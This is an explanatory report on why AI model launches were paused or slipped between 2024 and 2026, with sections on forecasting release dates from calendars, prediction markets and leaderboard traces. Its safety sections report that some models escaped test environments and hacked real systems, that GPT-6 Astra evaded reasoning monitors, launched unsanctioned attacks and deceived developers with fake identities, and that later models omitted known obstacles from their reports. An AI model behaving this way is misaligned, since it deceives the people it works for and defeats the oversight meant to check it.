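OpenAI may have found it quicker to move on to its next model than to repair GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab can adjust a filter in days, but a tendency to deceive comes from training, so fixing it means training the model further and repeating the tests. At OpenAI's pace of releases, the repaired model might have been ready at about the same time as its successor.

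### Pausing training and pausing a release

Several of the delays of 2026 affected training or internal use, and news reports sometimes described these as delayed launches.

| Lab | What waited | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The largest reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | More than two weeks |
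| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until 3 September | Some weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | From 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of a new model | Planned for November | Until January |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of a frontier model | Disclosed on 30 November | While it strengthened its controls |
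| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Disclosed on 30 November | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

Holding back a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does little about a model that breaks out of a test inside the lab. A training pause addresses that danger. Models from several labs escaped their test environments during the summer, and some hacked into real systems. Jackson also mentions that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, and that the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials.

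The two kinds of pause also affect the release calendar differently. OpenAI paused training on 20 September. By Gangwar's account, it still released two cheaper models in the following week, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had evidently finished the training they needed. A training pause is more likely to delay releases planned for some months later, when outsiders will find it hard to connect the delay to the pause.

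#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had been less willing to promise a pause. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argued in its revised policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

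Anthropic's position had changed by the end of November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several delays. The six-week delay fits a postponed training run better than the postponed release Johnson describes, because Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and Amodei said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress "by January".

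In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. He does not say there how many weeks the pause lasted. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing, and it will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train later ones. Delaying a release affects the launch date differently from delaying training, because a finished model that is waiting for better classifiers could come out as soon as they are ready, while a model that only starts pretraining in January must still go through all its later training and testing.

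### Was safety the real reason?

Safety is a convenient explanation for a delayed launch because it sounds responsible and outsiders can rarely check it. The lab may also be short of computing capacity or unhappy with the product, or it may want people to hear that its model is dangerously powerful.

The best evidence that OpenAI's concern about Astra was genuine is that it held back a training run for future versions, which had no bearing on the launch. Doing so slowed OpenAI's research and gave it no excuse for releasing Astra late. The expensive monitoring is also evidence that the concern was genuine. However, we can't tell from this how many weeks of the delay were due to safety, and OpenAI could have been finishing other parts of the product in the meantime.

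Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible commercial cost. OpenAI announced the decision the day before DevDay, its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a strong reason to avoid bad news about their products. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

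He expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt anyway, and accepted that AI executives' hyperbole had helped make their products seem extremely powerful. But he thought it was clear that many people in the industry believe their work is dangerous. The publicity theory is more plausible for Astra, because a Critical rating advertises the model's abilities as well as warning about them. It is harder to see what OpenAI gained by telling customers that its next flagship was less honest than the one they already had.

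Outside confirmation is limited. OpenAI included alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo in Astra's system card, but it based the Critical rating on its own trials, and Irregular's results were less alarming. The public account of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults comes from OpenAI. If the company published the model's test scores alongside GPT-6 Astra's, outsiders could at least judge whether the gap justified cancelling a flagship. Anthropic has gone further towards allowing future checks by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

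Real safety concerns can also coincide with other motives. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and several people who led or had led its safety work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios in August that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would leave if it didn't pause. Anthropic paired its announcement with a case for regulation. Amodei favours rules that would stop a lab from training or releasing a new model until it has suitable safeguards. Johnson understood that Anthropic paused partly to nudge rivals towards a larger halt.

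The government probably did not contribute to Astra's delay. The White House official described the delay as OpenAI's own plan, and OpenAI had openly blamed a government request for holding up GPT-5.6, so there is little reason to think it was hiding a similar request this time. Government involvement is still possible, since the 27 days before launch would have covered most of a 30-day federal review.

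Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that a lab should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of committing to a fixed delay. This makes sense because two weeks could be far too long or far too short, depending on the problem. Her approach also leaves the lab to decide when it has done enough. Freedman expected that decision to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

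### Launches that went ahead anyway

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra even though the model could sometimes, when told to, evade the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed the problem on launch day and said it was still investigating. It defended the release by saying that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that OpenAI had found no sign of the model hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text. That argument is reasonable if Astra behaves as well in real use as it did in tests, but weaker monitoring makes this harder to confirm.

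Astra also had one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. That day, UK AISI published a fuller account of the simulated attacks described in Astra's system card. Jackson quotes its finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The model often seemed to recognise the simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads UK AISI's alignment red team, found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had said were real.

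OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, which exceeded its instructions in tests, while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for the same kind of behaviour. The cancelled model may have been much worse. OpenAI had also found in most of its own tests that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model before it. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI requires a new model to be at least as well aligned as the last one.

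GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to explain that way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the model's system card. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a mild form of dishonesty, but GPT-6.2 Astra is meant for people's most demanding projects. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

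OpenAI launched both models regardless. The models also proved less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI did not announce a delay, but adjusted what they would refuse in high-risk areas, which Mowshowitz considered a partial fix. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, and the company increased its monitoring and alignment checks in response. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting the rating, but doubted that these measures would be enough when it mattered most.

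He also argued that the unchanged alignment scores were not reassuring. Models are getting better at recognising tests, he said, so a model with the same score as its predecessor may be less aligned.

Labs have released other models without outside confirmation that their safeguards or alignment were good enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify the final cyber safeguards, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 although Apollo had been unable to assess its alignment. In both cases, the lab relied on its own evidence. With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous ability, so it assumed the model had it and slowed down.

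## How often do announced release windows slip, and can outsiders predict a launch?

Between 2024 and 2026, labs or their heads publicly gave dated release windows for at least 12 models. Seven came out on time. Of the five that missed their windows, four were Grok models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which is now part of SpaceX. The median slip is zero, but the longest has passed 340 days, and two of the models never came out. Outsiders can often tell that a launch is likely within a month or two, but they are much worse at predicting the week.

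### What counts as a slip

The count includes a window only if the lab or its head announced it publicly before changing the plan. Leaks and press rumours don't count. The window also needs a definite end date, so "this summer" qualifies, if summer runs until the equinox, but "soon" does not. If a lab gave several windows for one model, the count uses the earliest that qualifies. The slip is the time from the end of the window to the model's first general availability, or zero if the launch is on time or early.

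This rule leaves out some well-known delays. Meta pushed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, back to June 2025 and then to the autumn or later, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), but Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The press expected DeepSeek V4 in February 2026, two months before it appeared, but DeepSeek had not promised a February release. Altman disclosed the original date for GPT-5.6's open launch, 26 June, only on that day.

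These were real delays. But if a plan becomes public only because the lab missed it, outsiders never hear about similar plans that the lab carried out on time, so counting such cases would make labs look less punctual than they are.

### Twelve announced windows

Most of the windows in the table come from the labs' own announcements or from posts by Altman and Musk on X.

| Model | Who gave the window, and when | Window | General availability | Slip in days | Stated cause |
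|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta, 9 April 2024 | Within a month | 18 April 2024 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic, 20 June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | 4 November 2024 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic, 20 June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | Never | No end | Unexplained |
| Grok 2 | Musk, July 2024 | August 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 0 | – |
| Grok 3 | Musk, July 2024 | By the end of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 | Unexplained |
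| o3-mini | Altman, 20 December 2024 | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 0 | – |
| o3 | Altman, 4 April 2025 | "A couple of weeks" | 16 April 2025 | 0 | – |
| Grok 3.5 | Musk, 29 April 2025 | The following week | Never under that name | No end | Unexplained |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Altman, 10 June 2025 | Later that summer | 5 August 2025 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | Altman, June 2025 | That summer | 7 August 2025 | 0 | – |
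| Grok 5 | Musk, August 2025 | By the end of 2025 | Not out by 7 December 2026 | At least 341 | Perhaps a software rewrite |
| Grok 4.5 | Musk, 25 May 2026 | Two to three weeks | 8 July 2026 | 23 | Unexplained |

The table includes only models that have a confirmed release date or are known not to have come out. It therefore omits Grok 4.6, which Musk promised for around 7 August 2026 (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*).

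The median slip across the 12 windows is zero days, counting the two models that never appeared as the longest slips. Slips for the other ten range from zero to at least 341 days. Five of the 12 windows were missed, a rate of 42%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%. Narrowing it to ten percentage points either side would take a random sample of nearly 100 windows, and these 12 were not randomly sampled.

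xAI missed four of its five announced windows, while the other labs together missed one of seven. If the five misses had fallen on the 12 models at random, xAI would have had four or more of them about 5% of the time. This suggests a real difference between labs, although Musk's missed dates are also unusually well known. He also presented some of them as hopes, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024 that Grok 3 would "hopefully" be out that year "if we're lucky".

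Updating a forecast as the launch approaches can make a lab's record better or worse. In February 2025, Musk said Grok 3 was a week or two away, and it came out within days. Anthropic was well within its first window for Claude 3.5 Haiku when, in October 2024, it narrowed the window to the end of that month, which it missed by four days.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

Whether the open-weight model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 was late depends on which window one uses. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* says the company had announced it for "this summer". But The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* says OpenAI originally planned to release it before the end of June, and Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI’s open model is delayed*, describes the target as early summer. June may therefore have been a plan that reporters knew about rather than a public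 promise.

On 10 June, Altman told people to expect the open-weight model "later this summer but not June", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He said the research team had done something unexpected and needed a bit longer. A month later, the press expected a launch in the week of 14 July. Altman confirmed that plan only when he called it off, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests, and he gave no new date. OpenAI's Aidan Clark added that the company could not withdraw the model once it was released, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

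| Window | How it became public | Last day | Slip in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the end of June | Press accounts of OpenAI's plan | 30 June | 36 |
| Later this summer | Altman's post of 10 June | 22 September | 0 |
| The week of 14 July | Press reports, confirmed by Altman when he postponed the launch | 18 July | 18 |

A reporter could therefore accurately call the model five weeks late, two and a half weeks late or on time. The dates also allow a rough split of the 36-day delay between its two stated causes. If OpenAI would have launched between 14 and 18 July without the safety tests, the research work accounts for 14 to 18 days and the tests for the remaining 18 to 22. This assumes that the model was otherwise ready in July, which only OpenAI knows.

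The count uses the summer window, which favours OpenAI. Using the end of June instead would raise the median slip for all 12 models from zero to 11.5 days. Because the median depends so much on one judgement about one model, we can't say with much confidence that labs are usually on time or that they are usually about a week and a half late.

### Grok 5 and its successive deadlines

Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 5 would be out before the end of that year. R&D World reported that this plan had slipped, and by late 2025 the target was the first quarter of 2026. The model was still unreleased on 7 December 2026, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article on Musk's plans for it.

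| Window | Last day | Slip by 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 341 days |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 251 days |
| Before the end of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| "Two or three months" from 10 November 2026 | About 10 February 2027 | Not yet due |

The software vendor CometAPI describes the end of 2026 as the latest public target. Musk's estimate of 10 November is vaguer and could extend into February, so a January launch would miss the end-of-2026 target but could still fall within Musk's estimate.

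Some dates that circulated for Grok 5 don't belong in the table. In April 2026, Code Mastery Centre wrote in *Grok 5* (2026) that a public beta was "now expected" in the second quarter, without saying who expected it. Blogs and release trackers often repeat dates like this until they look like promises. Readers can look for the lab's original post or speech, and if there isn't one, the lab has not missed a date it announced.

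Musk has also changed what he plans to build. In November 2025 he described Grok 5 as a model with 6 trillion parameters. The following April he said xAI was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he said xAI would train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced over 25 years. Repeatedly adding requirements makes a model hard to finish on schedule, although his statements don't show which change caused the delay.

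Grok 4.5 had a similar but shorter history. Musk said in late May 2026 that the underlying model had finished its main training and would come out in two to three weeks, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). That window ended around 15 June, but the model was only entering private testing at SpaceX and Tesla on 28 June, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk then named 9 July as the release date. Axios reported the launch on 8 July, a day before that date and about 23 days after the first window ended.

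On the day he announced the private test, Musk also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.7 was still unfinished on 12 September, and in early December several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta. Even if xAI trained every version from scratch, four version numbers in six months is fewer than the one a month he promised.

### Why launches slip

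The causes are easier to sort if one includes delays that fall outside the count.

Poor test results can delay a model even when it is safe. On 12 September 2026, Musk postponed Grok 4.7 by a few days because its reinforcement learning had probably penalised long answers too heavily, causing the model to give up too early on hard problems, according to 鞭牛士's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026). This explanation is unusually specific. Behemoth had a more serious problem, since Meta's engineers reportedly struggled to improve it substantially.

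Infrastructure work probably contributed to Grok 5's delay. Musk said the team had spent about six to eight months on a C and C++ rewrite of the software it uses to train and run models. He presented the rewrite as an investment that would benefit new models rather than as the reason for the delay, but it took up much of the period in which Grok 5 was late. Computing capacity was also one of the reasons Altman gave for postponing GPT-5 by "a few months" in April 2025. He said that OpenAI wanted enough capacity for the demand it expected, that combining the model's parts was harder than the company had thought, and that the extra time would make the model much better.

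Safety tests delayed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, and safety concerns contributed to the delay of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A government request delayed GPT-5.6.

Labs gave no clear reason for most of the missed windows in the table. Anthropic removed Claude 3.5 Opus from its documentation. One report said the company had finished training the model and decided that releasing it made no economic sense. Grok 3.5 seems to have become Grok 4, which came out on 9 July 2025. If the two count as the same model, Musk missed his window by 59 days.

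Some explanations are also suspiciously flattering to the lab. Altman attributed the open-weight model's June delay to an "amazing" result, which may be true, but a company would also want customers to believe that about a late product. An explanation is more credible when it embarrasses the lab, as with Grok 4.7, or when someone outside the lab can confirm it, as with GPT-5.6.

None of the five missed windows in the table was attributed to safety tests or a government request. The delays that were attributed to those causes all affected plans the labs had not announced. Slips from announced windows are therefore a poor measure of how often safety work holds up a launch.

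### What the count misses

News outlets report missed release dates more often than kept ones, so samples drawn from news coverage overstate how often releases slip. Grok 2 appeared within the month Musk had named, which attracted much less comment than the late arrival of Grok 3.

When a lab announces a vague release window, nobody can prove that the lab missed it. In February 2025, Altman said GPT-4.5 was "weeks" away and GPT-5 "months" away. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 nearly six months later. Both forecasts were right, but almost any date would have fit them. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI promised o3-pro in "a few weeks" and released it eight weeks later.

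"Early next year" is just as vague. Google used it in December 2023 for Gemini Ultra, which arrived on 8 February. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used much the same words in October 2024 for the first Llama 4 models, which arrived on 5 April. If "early" means the first quarter, Llama 4 was five days late. In December 2024, Altman said OpenAI's o3 would follow "shortly after" o3-mini, but the gap between them was two and a half months. The table still gives o3 a slip of zero because "shortly after" sets no deadline, so the count starts in April, when Altman gave a window with an end.

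Many launches, like Fable 5's, have no announced window, so they can't count as slips even if the lab missed several internal deadlines.

The quiet summer of 2026 is another example. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the state of the industry on 19 August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although the labs had not formally agreed to such limits. Astra's delay does not count as a slipped release window, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

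These biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. News coverage probably inflates the miss rate, while vagueness and silence make it understate how often labs miss their own plans.

### Launches timed against rivals

Labs also bring dates forward. In December 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later that month but moved it up because of pressure from Google's Gemini 3, which had come out on 18 November. Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI's Fidji Simo acknowledged that the extra resources had helped but said the code red was not why GPT-5.2 came out that week.

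If The Verge was right, OpenAI spent less time on GPT-5.2 than it had planned. That could matter for safety, since outside testers typically get only about five working days. However, there is no public evidence that OpenAI shortened any particular test of the model.

The clearest race took place on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch reported that both launches were scheduled for 10 a.m. in California and that Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. The change suggests that the companies cared about who was first, though it was too small to have affected testing.

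Other launches fell close together without any direct evidence of intent:

- OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.
- OpenAI's open-weight model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out on the same day, 5 August 2025.
- DeepSeek V4 followed GPT-5.5 by a day, and GPT-6 Astra followed Fable 5.1 by two.
- Grok 4.5 came out a day before Musk's date of 9 July 2026, given in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). This put it one day ahead of GPT-5.6's general release.

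Some of these are probably coincidences. Suppose a lab has three rivals, and each releases an important model every 45 days on a date unrelated to anyone else's. A given launch would have about a 30% chance of falling within two days of a rival's. Launches also cluster for ordinary reasons, such as labs avoiding holidays and weekends. Showing that a lab matched a rival's date requires evidence that it changed its own plan, as with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

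### Forecasting from the calendar

The simplest way for an outsider to predict a launch is to assume that the lab will keep to its recent pace. OpenAI's general releases of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came 84, 49, 77, 57 and 74 days apart. Someone who expected each gap to equal the previous one would have been wrong by 35, 28, 20 and 17 days. Forecasts with errors of this size are accurate enough for planning a quarter's budget, but not for choosing the week of a product launch.

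The median gap of 74 days would have done better, with a typical error of ten days, but only because it was calculated from the same gaps it is tested on. Adding 74 days to 17 November 2026 gives a forecast of 30 January 2027 for OpenAI's next flagship, and the shortest and longest gaps give a range from 5 January to 9 February. The forecast leaves out training pauses, failed tests and government reviews, any of which could make it badly wrong.

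A forecast should at least beat this baseline. It should also predict some launches correctly, not just avoid false alarms. If a lab launches a flagship every 74 days, a forecaster who says "not this week" every week will be right about nine times in ten but miss every launch.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a deadline, so a price of 33 cents implies a probability of about 33%. Researchers call a set of contracts on the same question with different deadlines a deadline ladder.

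GPT-5.5 had such a ladder in April 2026, when traders put the chance of a release by 23 April at 87%, by 30 April at 93.5% and by 30 June at 96.9%, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI Executive Changes Impact Market Outlook for GPT-5.5 Release* (2026). The differences between these figures imply a 6.5% chance of a release in the last week of April and a 3.4% chance in May or June. OpenAI released the model on 23 April, as the traders had expected. The exact prices may be unreliable, because the article describes a rise from 95% to 96.9% as a slight fall.

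That same month, Polymarket traders gave Grok 5 about a 33% chance of coming out by 30 June, and it missed that date. Both forecasts favoured the actual outcome, and the traders were right to be more sceptical of Grok 5 than its announced windows suggested. However, two forecasts are too few to show how reliable such predictions are.

A price like the one for Grok 5 covers the whole period until the contract expires, so the implied chance of a launch in the near future is lower. If the chance of a launch is the same every day, a price *p* on a contract with *D* days left implies a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*h*/*D*) over the next *h* days. With 75 days left and a price of 33 cents, the implied chance of a launch in the next week is 3.7%.

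The best evidence on how well these markets predict timing comes from outside AI. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) analysed 1.24 billion Polymarket trades and used contracts on geopolitical conflicts to separate the information in prices about whether an event will happen from the information about when. Only about one eighth of it concerned when. One day before events such as military strikes and ceasefires became public, the market gave 56% of them a probability of at least 50%. It did so for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance.

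Fan and colleagues also took an expected date from each ladder, using the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. One day before the event, that date was typically 18 days too late. In eight of the 50 cases, no deadline had reached 50 cents. Of 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before their event, 35 were false alarms, having closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day.

Model launches may be easier to predict than strikes. Diplomatic talks and calls, which many people must prepare, had a median price of 97 cents the day before, compared with 32 cents for strikes. A launch also involves many people, including partners, testers and journalists with advance briefings, and labs often want the public to expect it. But a lab can postpone a launch by a week without notice, while a central bank almost never postpones an announcement that way. The study covered no AI releases, so this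 comparison is only a guess.

Outsiders can learn more from these markets by looking at the contracts for every deadline instead of just one. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods on the geopolitical data, at settings where each caught half of the events. Warnings of an event within seven days were right 26.5% of the time using all the deadlines and 21.1% using a single contract, so most warnings were wrong with either method.

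Fan and colleagues also criticise the accuracy figures that Polymarket publishes. Because 74% of its settled yes-or-no markets ended in "no", a market can score well just by having low prices. For model releases, a fairer measure would be the share of launches that traders priced as likely a day and a week beforehand.

### Betting on inside knowledge

A lab's employees may know the launch date, which gives them an advantage over outsiders. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). The winners may have had inside information, but the press was already writing about an early release, so a well-informed outsider could have made the same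 bet.

The evidence of insider trading became stronger in February 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so the trades may not have concerned a model's release. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces part of the Wired report, including an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023. Some were bets on when GPT-5 and the video model Sora would be released.

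The most suspicious bets were on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 accounts with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the date, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Unusual Whales selected its cases by features such as account age and bet size, which can suggest inside knowledge but can't prove it.

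In a better-known case, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in May 2026 with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from confidential company information. The bets concerned Google's annual list of popular searches, according to Android Authority's *A Google employee allegedly used insider info to manipulate Polymarket bets* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* refers only to "Google-related trades", which readers could easily take to mean bets on model releases. The charges are allegations, and even if prosecutors prove them, they would not show whether anyone traded on a launch date.

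Researchers have had trouble measuring how common such trading is. Nechepurenko (*Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 2026) tried to calculate how far prices had moved towards the right answer before the news became public. Of 12,708 markets where insiders might have had an advantage, only 88 gave a usable score, and only 12 of those scores stayed reliable when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. Another team, whose work Nechepurenko summarises, looked at individual accounts and flagged about $143 million in suspicious profits across many subjects.

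Insider trading could make the market a better guide for outsiders, because informed bets move the price towards the actual outcome. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called this incentive to divulge information "cool". But the benefit to outsiders is probably small. If the browser bets were typical, inside information reaches the market less than two days before a launch. In the geopolitical data, Fan and colleagues found that adding recent purchases by new, large or previously successful accounts to the current price did not improve predictions.

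### Traces in catalogues and on leaderboards

Labs have to test a model on real systems before launch, which can leave public traces. The model's name may appear in a website's code or in the catalogue where developers choose models. Labs also put unreleased models on public leaderboards under false names, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

Some of these traces came from models that were about to launch. A strong, unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena in late April 2024. Related versions followed in early May, and when OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, it confirmed that one of those versions was GPT-4o. In April 2025, a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models. It was an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about ten days later.

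Code found on xAI's website in December 2024 mentioned Grok 2.5, so observers thought that model might arrive before Grok 3, but xAI launched Grok 3 next. A name in code can be left over from an abandoned plan or belong to a model the lab uses only internally. Anthropic's documentation also once mentioned Claude 3.5 Opus, and the later removal of the name was a better clue to what Anthropic would release than the mention had been.

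Nobody has published a full count of how often such traces lead to a launch, and people remember the ones that did. A useful record would list every unknown model when it first appeared, with a prediction of what it was and when it would come out. One such trace appeared in early December 2026, when 新智元 reported that people were sharing demonstrations supposedly made by an unreleased Claude Opus 5.6. Anthropic had not confirmed that the model existed, and the demonstrations gave no launch date.
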